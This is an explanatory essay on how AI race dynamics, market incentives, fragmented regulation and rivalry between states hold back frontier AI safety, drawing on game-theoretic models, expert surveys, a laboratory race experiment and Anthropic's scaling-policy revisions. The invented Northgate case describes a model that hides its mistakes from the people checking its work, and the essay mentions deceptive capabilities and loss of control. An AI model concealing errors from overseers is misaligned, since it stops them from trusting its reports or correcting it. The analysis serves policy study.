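# Regulatory, market and geopolitical obstacles to AI safety, and which can be moved

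## What is the argument that markets and politics stand in the way of AI safety?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, analyse data and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Training one takes specialised chips, large data centres and more capital than most organisations can raise, so few companies do it. They include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States, and Alibaba and Moonshot in China. These companies depend on the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, observes that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private firms make the most important decisions, with little regulation and out of public view.

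For models of this kind, AI safety means keeping them from causing large-scale harm. A model could cause such harm by accident, for example by failing inside a system that millions of people rely on. Someone could also misuse a model, for example to attack a power grid, or humans could lose control of a model that pursues aims its makers did not intend and cannot stop. Biased hiring software and lost privacy are serious harms too, but they raise different questions and often have their own laws.

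The argument is that markets and politics put pressure on the people who build and govern AI models, leading them to do less for safety than they could, and often less than they would like. It concerns whether they have enough motive to use existing safety knowledge and fund more research. People easily confuse this with the scientific question of whether anyone knows how to make a very capable model safe and check that it is. A full answer to the scientific question would not settle the question of motive, because a company might still be unwilling to use a safe method that delays its product by six months. Motive is not enough either, since even a company with every reason to be careful cannot apply a technique that nobody has invented.

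### Externalities and races to the bottom

The core of the argument is the economic concept of an externality, a cost that a person or company imposes on others and therefore leaves out of its decisions. The textbook case is a factory that pollutes a river. Similarly, an AI company that releases a flawed model collects the revenue, while much of the damage may fall on people who never bought anything from it. Airlines and drug makers also put the public at risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give those firms a reason to prevent harm, whereas the equivalents for AI are at an early stage or missing.

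A collective-action problem arises when everyone in a group would be better off if all held back, yet each member does better by going ahead. Suppose that each of five companies can skip a safety test. Skipping earns a company 10 units and causes 30 units of expected damage, split equally among the five, say through lost public trust. A company that skips gains 10 and suffers 6, so it comes out 4 ahead whatever its rivals do. But if all five skip, each gains 10 and suffers 30, ending up 20 worse off than if none had. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on coordination failures, adds that the temptation grows with the size of the group if the gain and the total damage from each decision stay fixed. With ten companies, one that skips suffers only 3 units of the damage it causes.

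When competitors skip safety, they enter a race to the bottom in which each cuts safety because the others might, and all are worse off.

Frontier AI plausibly involves both a collective-action problem and an externality, which call for different remedies. In a collective-action problem, the damage falls mainly on the companies themselves, so they share an interest in a pact and need a way to trust it. Companies have much less reason to want a pact when the damage falls mainly on the public, as it does with an externality, so an outsider such as a court, regulator or insurer has to make them take that damage into account.

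Some groups do solve their collective-action problems, and Dasdan reviews the conditions under which restraint can last. Players who meet repeatedly can keep to it if they are patient and can detect and punish cheating. In what game theorists call a stag hunt, each player prefers to hold back if it expects the others to do so, so assurance may be enough. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can manage shared resources where the group is small, its boundaries are clear, and members can monitor one another and apply graduated penalties. The group in frontier AI is small, but it is much less certain that its members can monitor one another. Dasdan is pessimistic, rating AI as less favourable to coordination on most of eight dimensions than the cases in which arms control succeeded, though these are qualitative judgements by a single author. Researchers have used formal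 models of AI races to vary these assumptions and reach more precise results.

### The argument in premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Commercial competition rewards speed. The company with the better model wins customers, investment and staff, while the benefits of caution go to everyone, including rivals that showed none.
2. Rules are fragmented. Different states, countries and agencies set different requirements for the same AI systems, and no single authority can bind all the competitors.
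3. Development outruns rule-making. Companies release new models every few months, and legislatures often take years to pass a law.
4. Security rivalry makes restraint look dangerous. Governments that regard AI as a source of military and economic power fear that slowing down would hand the lead to an adversary.
5. Therefore companies and governments will tend to provide less safety than they could, and goodwill alone will not close the gap.

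*Managing the race to the moon* (Walter, 2024), a survey of AI policy around the world, already described technology that outpaces legislation, differing legal standards that make agreement between countries hard, and a fear among some writers of a race to the bottom. Chatham House gives a fuller and more pessimistic account, in which an enforceable agreement between the United States and China is politically untenable at present and durable international governance may come only in response to a crisis. The argument above does not depend on either claim, since Premise 4 requires only that rivalry increases the disadvantages of restraint.

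Chatham House also compares private spending with public budgets. Industry estimates put the 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $527 billion, while the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. The comparison is a little unfair, because a regulator needs only enough staff and computing power to test models for itself. But Chatham House finds that agencies largely lack both and rely on what developers choose to report or let them see.

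An invented case shows how the four pressures interact. A company, Northgate, discovers that its new model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people checking its work. Finding out why would take three months, but a competitor will release a similar model in five weeks, and Northgate's largest customers are ready to switch. Northgate's managers would accept a three-month wait if the law imposed it on everyone. But their state requires only a published report, and the competitor's state requires nothing. A national bill would set one rule for both companies, but its drafters began work two years ago and its tests would not detect hidden mistakes. A legislator proposes adding such a test and a waiting period. The defence ministry objects that a foreign laboratory is four months behind and will not wait. The amendment fails, and Northgate releases the model.

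Nobody in the story is reckless. Competition makes Northgate want a common rule, but regulation is fragmented, so none exists. The one candidate was drafted so slowly that it is out of date, and rivalry blocks the attempt to fix it. The outcome could have changed at two points. Northgate would have had different incentives at the start if customers had cared about hidden mistakes, and the ministry would have had a weaker case if the rival laboratory had been two years behind.

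### What 272 experts made of these risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. Two of these risks, "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", correspond closely to the argument. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Participants rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, which 68 did for competitive dynamics and 155 for governance failure. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations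 make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy.

The study's definition of competitive dynamics covers races between developers and between states, so it combines premises 1 and 4. The study defines governance failure as oversight that does not keep pace with development, which is close to premise 3. It has no separate category for fragmentation.

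Under business as usual, the experts gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to deceive or to help design weapons, and with the actual use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The mean probability of catastrophe was 16.6% for competitive dynamics, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order of these risks is uncertain. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports a figure of 14% for governance failure. The panel put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more, so figures like these were common.

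Competition ranks beside weapons because it makes accidents and misuse more likely. In an interview with Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Adding the percentages together would therefore be a mistake, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns.

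With pragmatic efforts, the experts' figure for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues caution that the drop has several possible explanations: the experts may have thought racing was one of the easier problems to fix, they may have assumed that remedies were already under way, or the figure may have had further to fall because it started high. The last explanation looks incomplete, because the figure for dangerous capabilities started about five points higher and fell by roughly the same amount, to 12%. But different people rated the two risks, and Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so each expert may have had different policies in mind.

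The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparisons. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a track record in forecasting, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Only nine participants reported working at a frontier AI company. The threshold for a catastrophe is also lower than the word suggests. One participant pointed out that it would be met if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for one year.

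The experts' typical estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, but they disagreed most, and sharply, about the probability of catastrophe. When they were asked to name their three greatest concerns among all 24 risks, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular answer. In written comments, one expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% and called governance failure a direct cause of racing and unsafe deployment. Another thought industry could ease the race with "very easy things". This expert suggested that developers set up a jointly owned insurance company, use it to police one another and agree on minimum standards, perhaps after some prompting from government. Developers would have good reason to join, because a disaster at one company would bring public anger and regulation on all of them. The same expert was less sure about rivalry between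 countries.

### Objections, and three tests of tractability

The main objection to premise 1 is that markets also reward safety, because customers, insurers and investors avoid products that might ruin them. The insurance plan relies on this objection. Critics of premise 2 reply that varied rules can help, since one state can try what another will not and everyone can learn from the result. An objection to premise 3 is that premature rules do harm by writing a mistaken guess about where the danger lies into law. Sceptics of premise 4 say that companies and officials exaggerate the rivalry, sometimes to justify refusing limits they dislike anyway. Each of these objections could be partly right.

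Even a sound argument would not show where to start. Saeri and colleagues asked how bad each risk was and who should deal with it, but not which measures would work. It may be impossible to shift the worst obstacle but possible to remove a lesser one with a single vote. An obstacle is tractable to the extent that identifiable actors can reduce it, with available means, in the next few years. Three tests help to judge tractability.

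The first question is who could move the obstacle. The answer has to be a particular legislature, regulator, company or customer, because a duty shared by everyone can end up being performed by no one. That party also needs a reason to act. In the Northgate story, the people who could impose a wait were the ones who least wanted to.

Obstacles also differ in what it would take to move them. A regulator may be able to demand test results under a law already in force. A treaty would require governments that distrust each other to agree on inspection, and according to Chatham House, China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

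The last test is how much risk would fall if the obstacle moved. It is the hardest to apply, because removing an obstacle doesn't always reduce the danger. A national law that overrode every state law on AI would end fragmentation within the country. But if it required less of Northgate and its competitor than the stricter state had, the risk would go up.

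## Why would companies that fear a catastrophe still race?

Some leaders of AI companies have warned publicly that the race to build AI could end in a disaster that ruins them too, while pushing hard to build it (UChicago Harris, 2026). Competition more easily explains why a company would hurry if it thought the danger was small or would fall on somebody else. These leaders may not mean their warnings. Economists and game theorists have offered another explanation, in which the warnings are sincere and racing is still each company's best choice.

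These models show which assumptions are enough to produce a dangerous race, and so what would have to change to prevent one, though they cannot predict what particular companies will do.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

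A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1. If a rival does so instead, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has high enmity even towards a rival it admires.

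Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The outcome then depends on the lead, Δ, which is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety. To do that, the runner-up has to go just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning at that level would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as the second figure is at least as large as the first, which is true for any s up to Δ/e. In equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing its choice alone, the probability of disaster is therefore

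1 − Δ/e,

or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%. The runner-up could win only by cutting its safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2, the same as it gets by staying behind (0.5 × 0.4). If enmity rises to 1, second place is worth nothing, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. But with a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader takes every precaution. So the danger is greatest in close races between teams that care a lot about winning.

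Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all possible leads, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to skimping on precautions. They compare three states of knowledge, and the table applies their formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
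|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, except at higher values of μ when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, a race is always safest when no team knows how advanced any team is, including itself. When enmity between teams is low, though, it can be safer for every team to know about all the others than to know only about itself. The model covers only information about who is ahead. Teams can't inspect a rival's precautions and relax, so the result doesn't rule out that this kind of openness could calm a race. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that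 secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

The formula also suggests that making it less painful to lose would reduce the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to companies that promise to donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose they pledge half the prize to good causes and value each dollar donated at 80% of a dollar kept. By the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.5 then falls to about 0.28, and with a lead of 0.2 the probability of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. The risk falls because the companies are competing for a smaller private prize, even though they are no kinder than before.

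All this assumes that coming first is worth a lot, which may be false. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that later entrants often do better than pioneers. They can use the pioneer's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. AI development may also be a race with no finish line. Companies would still hurry to stay ahead, especially when the gaps between them were small, but a company that fell behind could take the lead later. In Armstrong's terms, enmity would be lower.

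### The prize and the shared danger

A company in such a race has two reasons to go faster than the group would choose. It wants the prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each reason contributes.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and each company chooses the share for capability research. A larger share ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three stood to gain.

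Gan asks when a company would accept one more month of delay. The benefit is a cut in the cumulative hazard, roughly the total danger over the whole period. The company accepts if the cut is larger than a threshold, which Gan calls a hurdle. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint gains, the hurdle is just the cost of waiting for profits, 0.25% a month. For a company that races, it is

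Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, and κ is how strongly a head start improves a company's chance of the prize. With Gan's values this comes to (3 × 0.25%) + (7.5% × 2 × 0.5), or about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule. The first term is three times the cost of waiting because each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The second term, which is ten times larger, comes from the contest.

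The contest is not winner-take-all. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Even so, the results of racing differ greatly from those of following a common rule.

| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
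| Three companies, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row nearly stops capability research, so it is more a benchmark than a proposal. The version that allows a year's delay is easier to imagine as a law, but it achieves well under half of the reduction.

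Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if the companies first have to count all the hazard their own research adds, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two forces multiply each other, so the contest's share depends on which one Gan removes first. Its average over both orders is 65%.

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single company cuts its research to the level in the third row, its rivals slow down only partly, from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of what a rule binding all three would achieve. A voluntary promise by all three would not hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

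More safety research helps, but companies offset some of the benefit. In Gan's model, when every company must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, they put all the rest into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also governs their speed. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

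Gan's most surprising result is that open source could end the race. In the model, if every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead of the others. Each company's research would also advance everyone's models and raise everyone's risk, so each would take the whole danger into account. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone telling them to. Gan notes that real openness falls short of this ideal because companies publish late, keep part of their work private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. The model also deals mainly with loss of control and leaves out criminal use of published methods, which is a common reason for keeping such methods secret.

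The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took, along with the number of companies, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that arrived at them by judgement. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that this would be their best choice. The model calculates how much more slowly the same companies would go under a common rule if the scenario were right, but it gives no evidence that a real race would take 18 months. It also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, and that companies earn no revenue from customers along the way.

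Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe. The common rule then lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing company's hurdle drops to 1.7% a month, about seven times that of the common rule. The contest now explains 44% of the gap on average, so the shared danger matters more than the prize. The calibration breaks down when the probability of catastrophe is below about 12%, because impatience and the shared danger alone would push companies past the assumed level of research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they are not directly comparable, but a reader who prefers such figures has little reason to attribute most of the gap to the prize, even though the companies would still race.

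### Racing at an expected loss

Neither model so far explains why a company would stay in a race that it expects to make it worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

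Dziuda argues in the interview with UChicago Harris that a catastrophe hits a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose, for illustration, that a company would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and that two rivals are already racing, which creates a 40% chance of one. If the company stays out, it expects to lose 40. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 45%, but the company also has a one-in-three chance of winning a prize of 60 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then 45 − 11, or 34. The company is therefore better off joining than staying out, even though none of the three would lose anything if they all stayed out.

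This would explain how a chief executive could sincerely call AI dangerous and ask for regulation, yet still order more chips. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Asking for regulation is therefore weak evidence of public spirit, and racing is weak evidence that a company disbelieves its own warnings.

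Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety towards speed. In Gan's model, each new company brings its own computing power, and in the cases Gan calculates, the risk still rises with the number of companies. Armstrong and colleagues reached a similar result with a third model. This agreement is some evidence for the result, but all three models leave out the harms to society when a few companies control an important technology, such as higher prices and concentrated power.

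Models differ on how rivals would respond if one company slowed down first, so a company deciding whether to slow down alone could find support for either choice. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down too if one company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small compared with the rest of what a company stands to gain, rivals may respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

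In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few competitors, companies spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk of catastrophe, but in a crowded market the risk rises. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small industry. A publicly funded project that put safety first might help by offering a safer route to the same technology and encouraging private companies to be more careful.

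Most of these models treat a long race as a single choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies adjust their speed during the race, and under some conditions they can then hold back without a government forcing them to. Researchers have also applied race models to rival states, whose stakes include security as well as profit.

### The race as a laboratory game

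*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as the models assume. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately.

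| Own choice | Payoff if the rival chose Safe | Payoff if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split them if they were level. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

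These rules make it very attractive to take a small risk. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe end up with 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright and earns 110.4 units, with a 10% chance of losing them, so the expected earnings are about 99. The rival gets less than 9.

The data did not support the researchers' main hypotheses, which they had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. A group with a 10% maximum, added later, seems to have taken more risks than the other two, although one figure caption gives the reverse of what its statistics imply.

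Further analysis, which the researchers had not planned, found a clearer pattern, with players tending to copy their rivals. In one version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but mainly when both had played Safe in the previous round. The result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival played Safe, being behind was associated with slightly fewer Unsafe choices in the estimate. So the experiment gives moderately good evidence that risk-taking spreads from one competitor to another, but only suggestive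 evidence that falling behind triggers it.

The study also had no players without a rival, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the game did not include the shared danger Gan describes, where one company's haste can ruin the others. Fernández Domingos and Han list both limits and add that real companies face regulation and care about their reputations. A board that spends months on a decision and consults lawyers and safety staff may well act differently from a player who has two minutes to choose.

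Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. In two-player races, seven models differed widely over the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The human average was 56%, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54%, but individual people varied much more than individual runs of most models. The human players' choices depended mostly on what the opponent had just done, while no single factor mattered most for all the models.

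In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place than in the lead (33% vs. 20%), which fits the falling-behind idea. When the prompt described the company's executive as a bold risk-taker, leaders instead took more risks than players who were behind. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

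Pham and colleagues are cautious about what this means, with good reason. They tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Replacing the words for the two options with arbitrary letters could also change its behaviour, even though the game was the same. That model was not among the seven in the main comparison, so the others may have followed the game better. Still, the study provides more evidence about language models and prompts than about AI companies. Its practical use is as a warning against treating language-model simulations of an AI race as forecasts.

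### When competition makes products safer

In all of these races, safety only slows a company down. The main objection to the premise that competition works against safety is that markets also reward safety. Tsoy (2026) makes this objection precise in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*.

Tsoy describes a supply chain in which one "upstream" company provides a language model and several competing "downstream" firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. The provider moves first, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then decide how much training to add before competing for customers.

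Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. A cartel would spend less on safety because business that moves from one agency to another is not a gain for the industry as a whole.

The size of the effect depends on the market. Suppose five agencies offer fairly similar services (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. If the agencies do some of the training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that each aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximise industry profit. That is still about 3% less than the level that would be best for industry profit and consumers' gains from trade combined, a measure that excludes the direct harm accidents do to consumers. With more agencies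 or more similar services, the agencies can exceed that level too.

The provider's safety work benefits every agency, so it is more useful when there are more agencies. But the provider earns its return only through negotiated fees, which leave part of the benefit with the agencies. It may therefore spend too little on safety, even when all the agencies would be better off paying it to do more. Each agency negotiates its fee separately, so nobody arranges a joint payment.

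More competition does not always mean more safety. It gives each firm a reason to outdo its rivals, but it also reduces profits and each firm's market share, which lowers the return on any improvement. In some cases the second effect outweighs the first and total investment falls. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never lower total investment, though very strict ones could make firms give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market.

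Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers fairly small, frequent errors that more training data can reduce, and it assumes that the firms closest to the customer pay for them. So it does not contradict Armstrong or Gan, who study a single disaster that ruins everyone. But it does show that the premise is too broad if it means that competition weakens every kind of safety. It also places the weak point in the chain at the provider, which is a frontier AI company's role when it sells access to its models.

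### Which harms buyers punish

Askell and colleagues describe when markets can be expected to reward safety. Buyers must know how safe a product is, either before they buy it or from the harm it does afterwards. They must also care about safety and be able to switch to something safer. The company must understand its product's risks and plan far enough ahead to value its reputation. If all these conditions hold, unsafe products sell badly or at a discount.

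Some AI failures meet these conditions well. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer notices, complains and can try another product. The same goes for a chatbot that insults people or invents a refund policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly says that, for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in safety. Companies also have a commercial reason to work on reliability, because an unreliable model is less useful.

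Hidden defects are harder for buyers to judge. Askell and colleagues compare complex AI models with aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Northgate's model would be especially hard to judge because it hid some of its mistakes. It might even look better than a competing model that hid none, since customers would see fewer errors.

Buyers also have little reason to punish companies for externalities, since the harm falls on other people. A police force may be satisfied with its facial recognition software even if the people being watched are not. Microsoft called for regulation of that technology. Askell and colleagues suggest that a company might do so because safeguards against misuse cost money, which it may never earn back without liability or rules.

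A catastrophe meets almost none of these conditions. It would probably be rare, so buyers would have no past cases to help them tell careful companies from careless ones. Most of the victims would not be customers. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so beyond a certain point extra damage costs it nothing. After a large enough disaster, there might be no future sales for customers to withhold. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore argues that frontier companies neglect the forward-looking research needed for such risks, even while they spend heavily on everyday reliability.

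Between these extremes are harms that the market punishes late, such as a large data leak or a cyberattack carried out with an AI model. These may anger customers, but only after the damage has shown them what to look for. A company deciding how much testing to do will anticipate that anger only if it is looking far enough ahead, and a close race makes companies look less far ahead.

Companies also have motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers to examine a bad case, but say they do not find this assumption plausible. Many of the people who run, invest in and work for these companies care how their products affect others. By 2019, employees of technology companies had already protested against particular projects. Askell and colleagues argue that such motives nearly always push towards caution, but warn that assuming pure self-interest can be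 self-fulfilling. A manager who is sure that every rival will cut corners has one more reason to do the same.

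## What have AI companies done when safety cost them time or money?

Anthropic is the fullest test of these theories because it made an unusually specific promise about safety and published each change to it. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, so it should resist competitive pressure better than most. Its record is therefore probably close to the best that can be expected from a company acting alone.

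The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first released in September 2023. The policy was an early example of a safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards.

### The promise to pause

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The 2023 version described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, since those levels were for models several generations away. If Anthropic became able to train more powerful models before it could protect them, it would pause training until the safeguards were ready.

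Armstrong's and Gan's models suggest that a promise like this will last while keeping it takes little time or money, and weaken when it takes a lot. Up to 2025, it took fairly little. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers for dangerous content. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said the burden on its operations was reasonable and that the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards.

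Anthropic (2026) lists small adjustments in a public history of the policy. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Both changes made the policy easier to comply with, although Anthropic judged that its lapses had posed minimal risk.

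### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the obligation to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding goals and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

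Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Second, politics had moved against regulation, so governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company alone might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers as "currently not possible", and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it.

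The last reason is the most persuasive, and it is a problem for voluntary promises in general. If no company can build a safeguard alone, a company that promises to pause until it exists is promising to stop competing. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason for dropping a pause, because when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed the earlier thresholds, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

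In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a significant lead over its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe, but it makes no such promise if they are close. As in Armstrong's model, the commitment is therefore weakest in a close race, when the danger is greatest.

In Perrigo's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), an article in *Time*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the change by arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the same article, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the plan for public risk reports. But he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment causing alarm.

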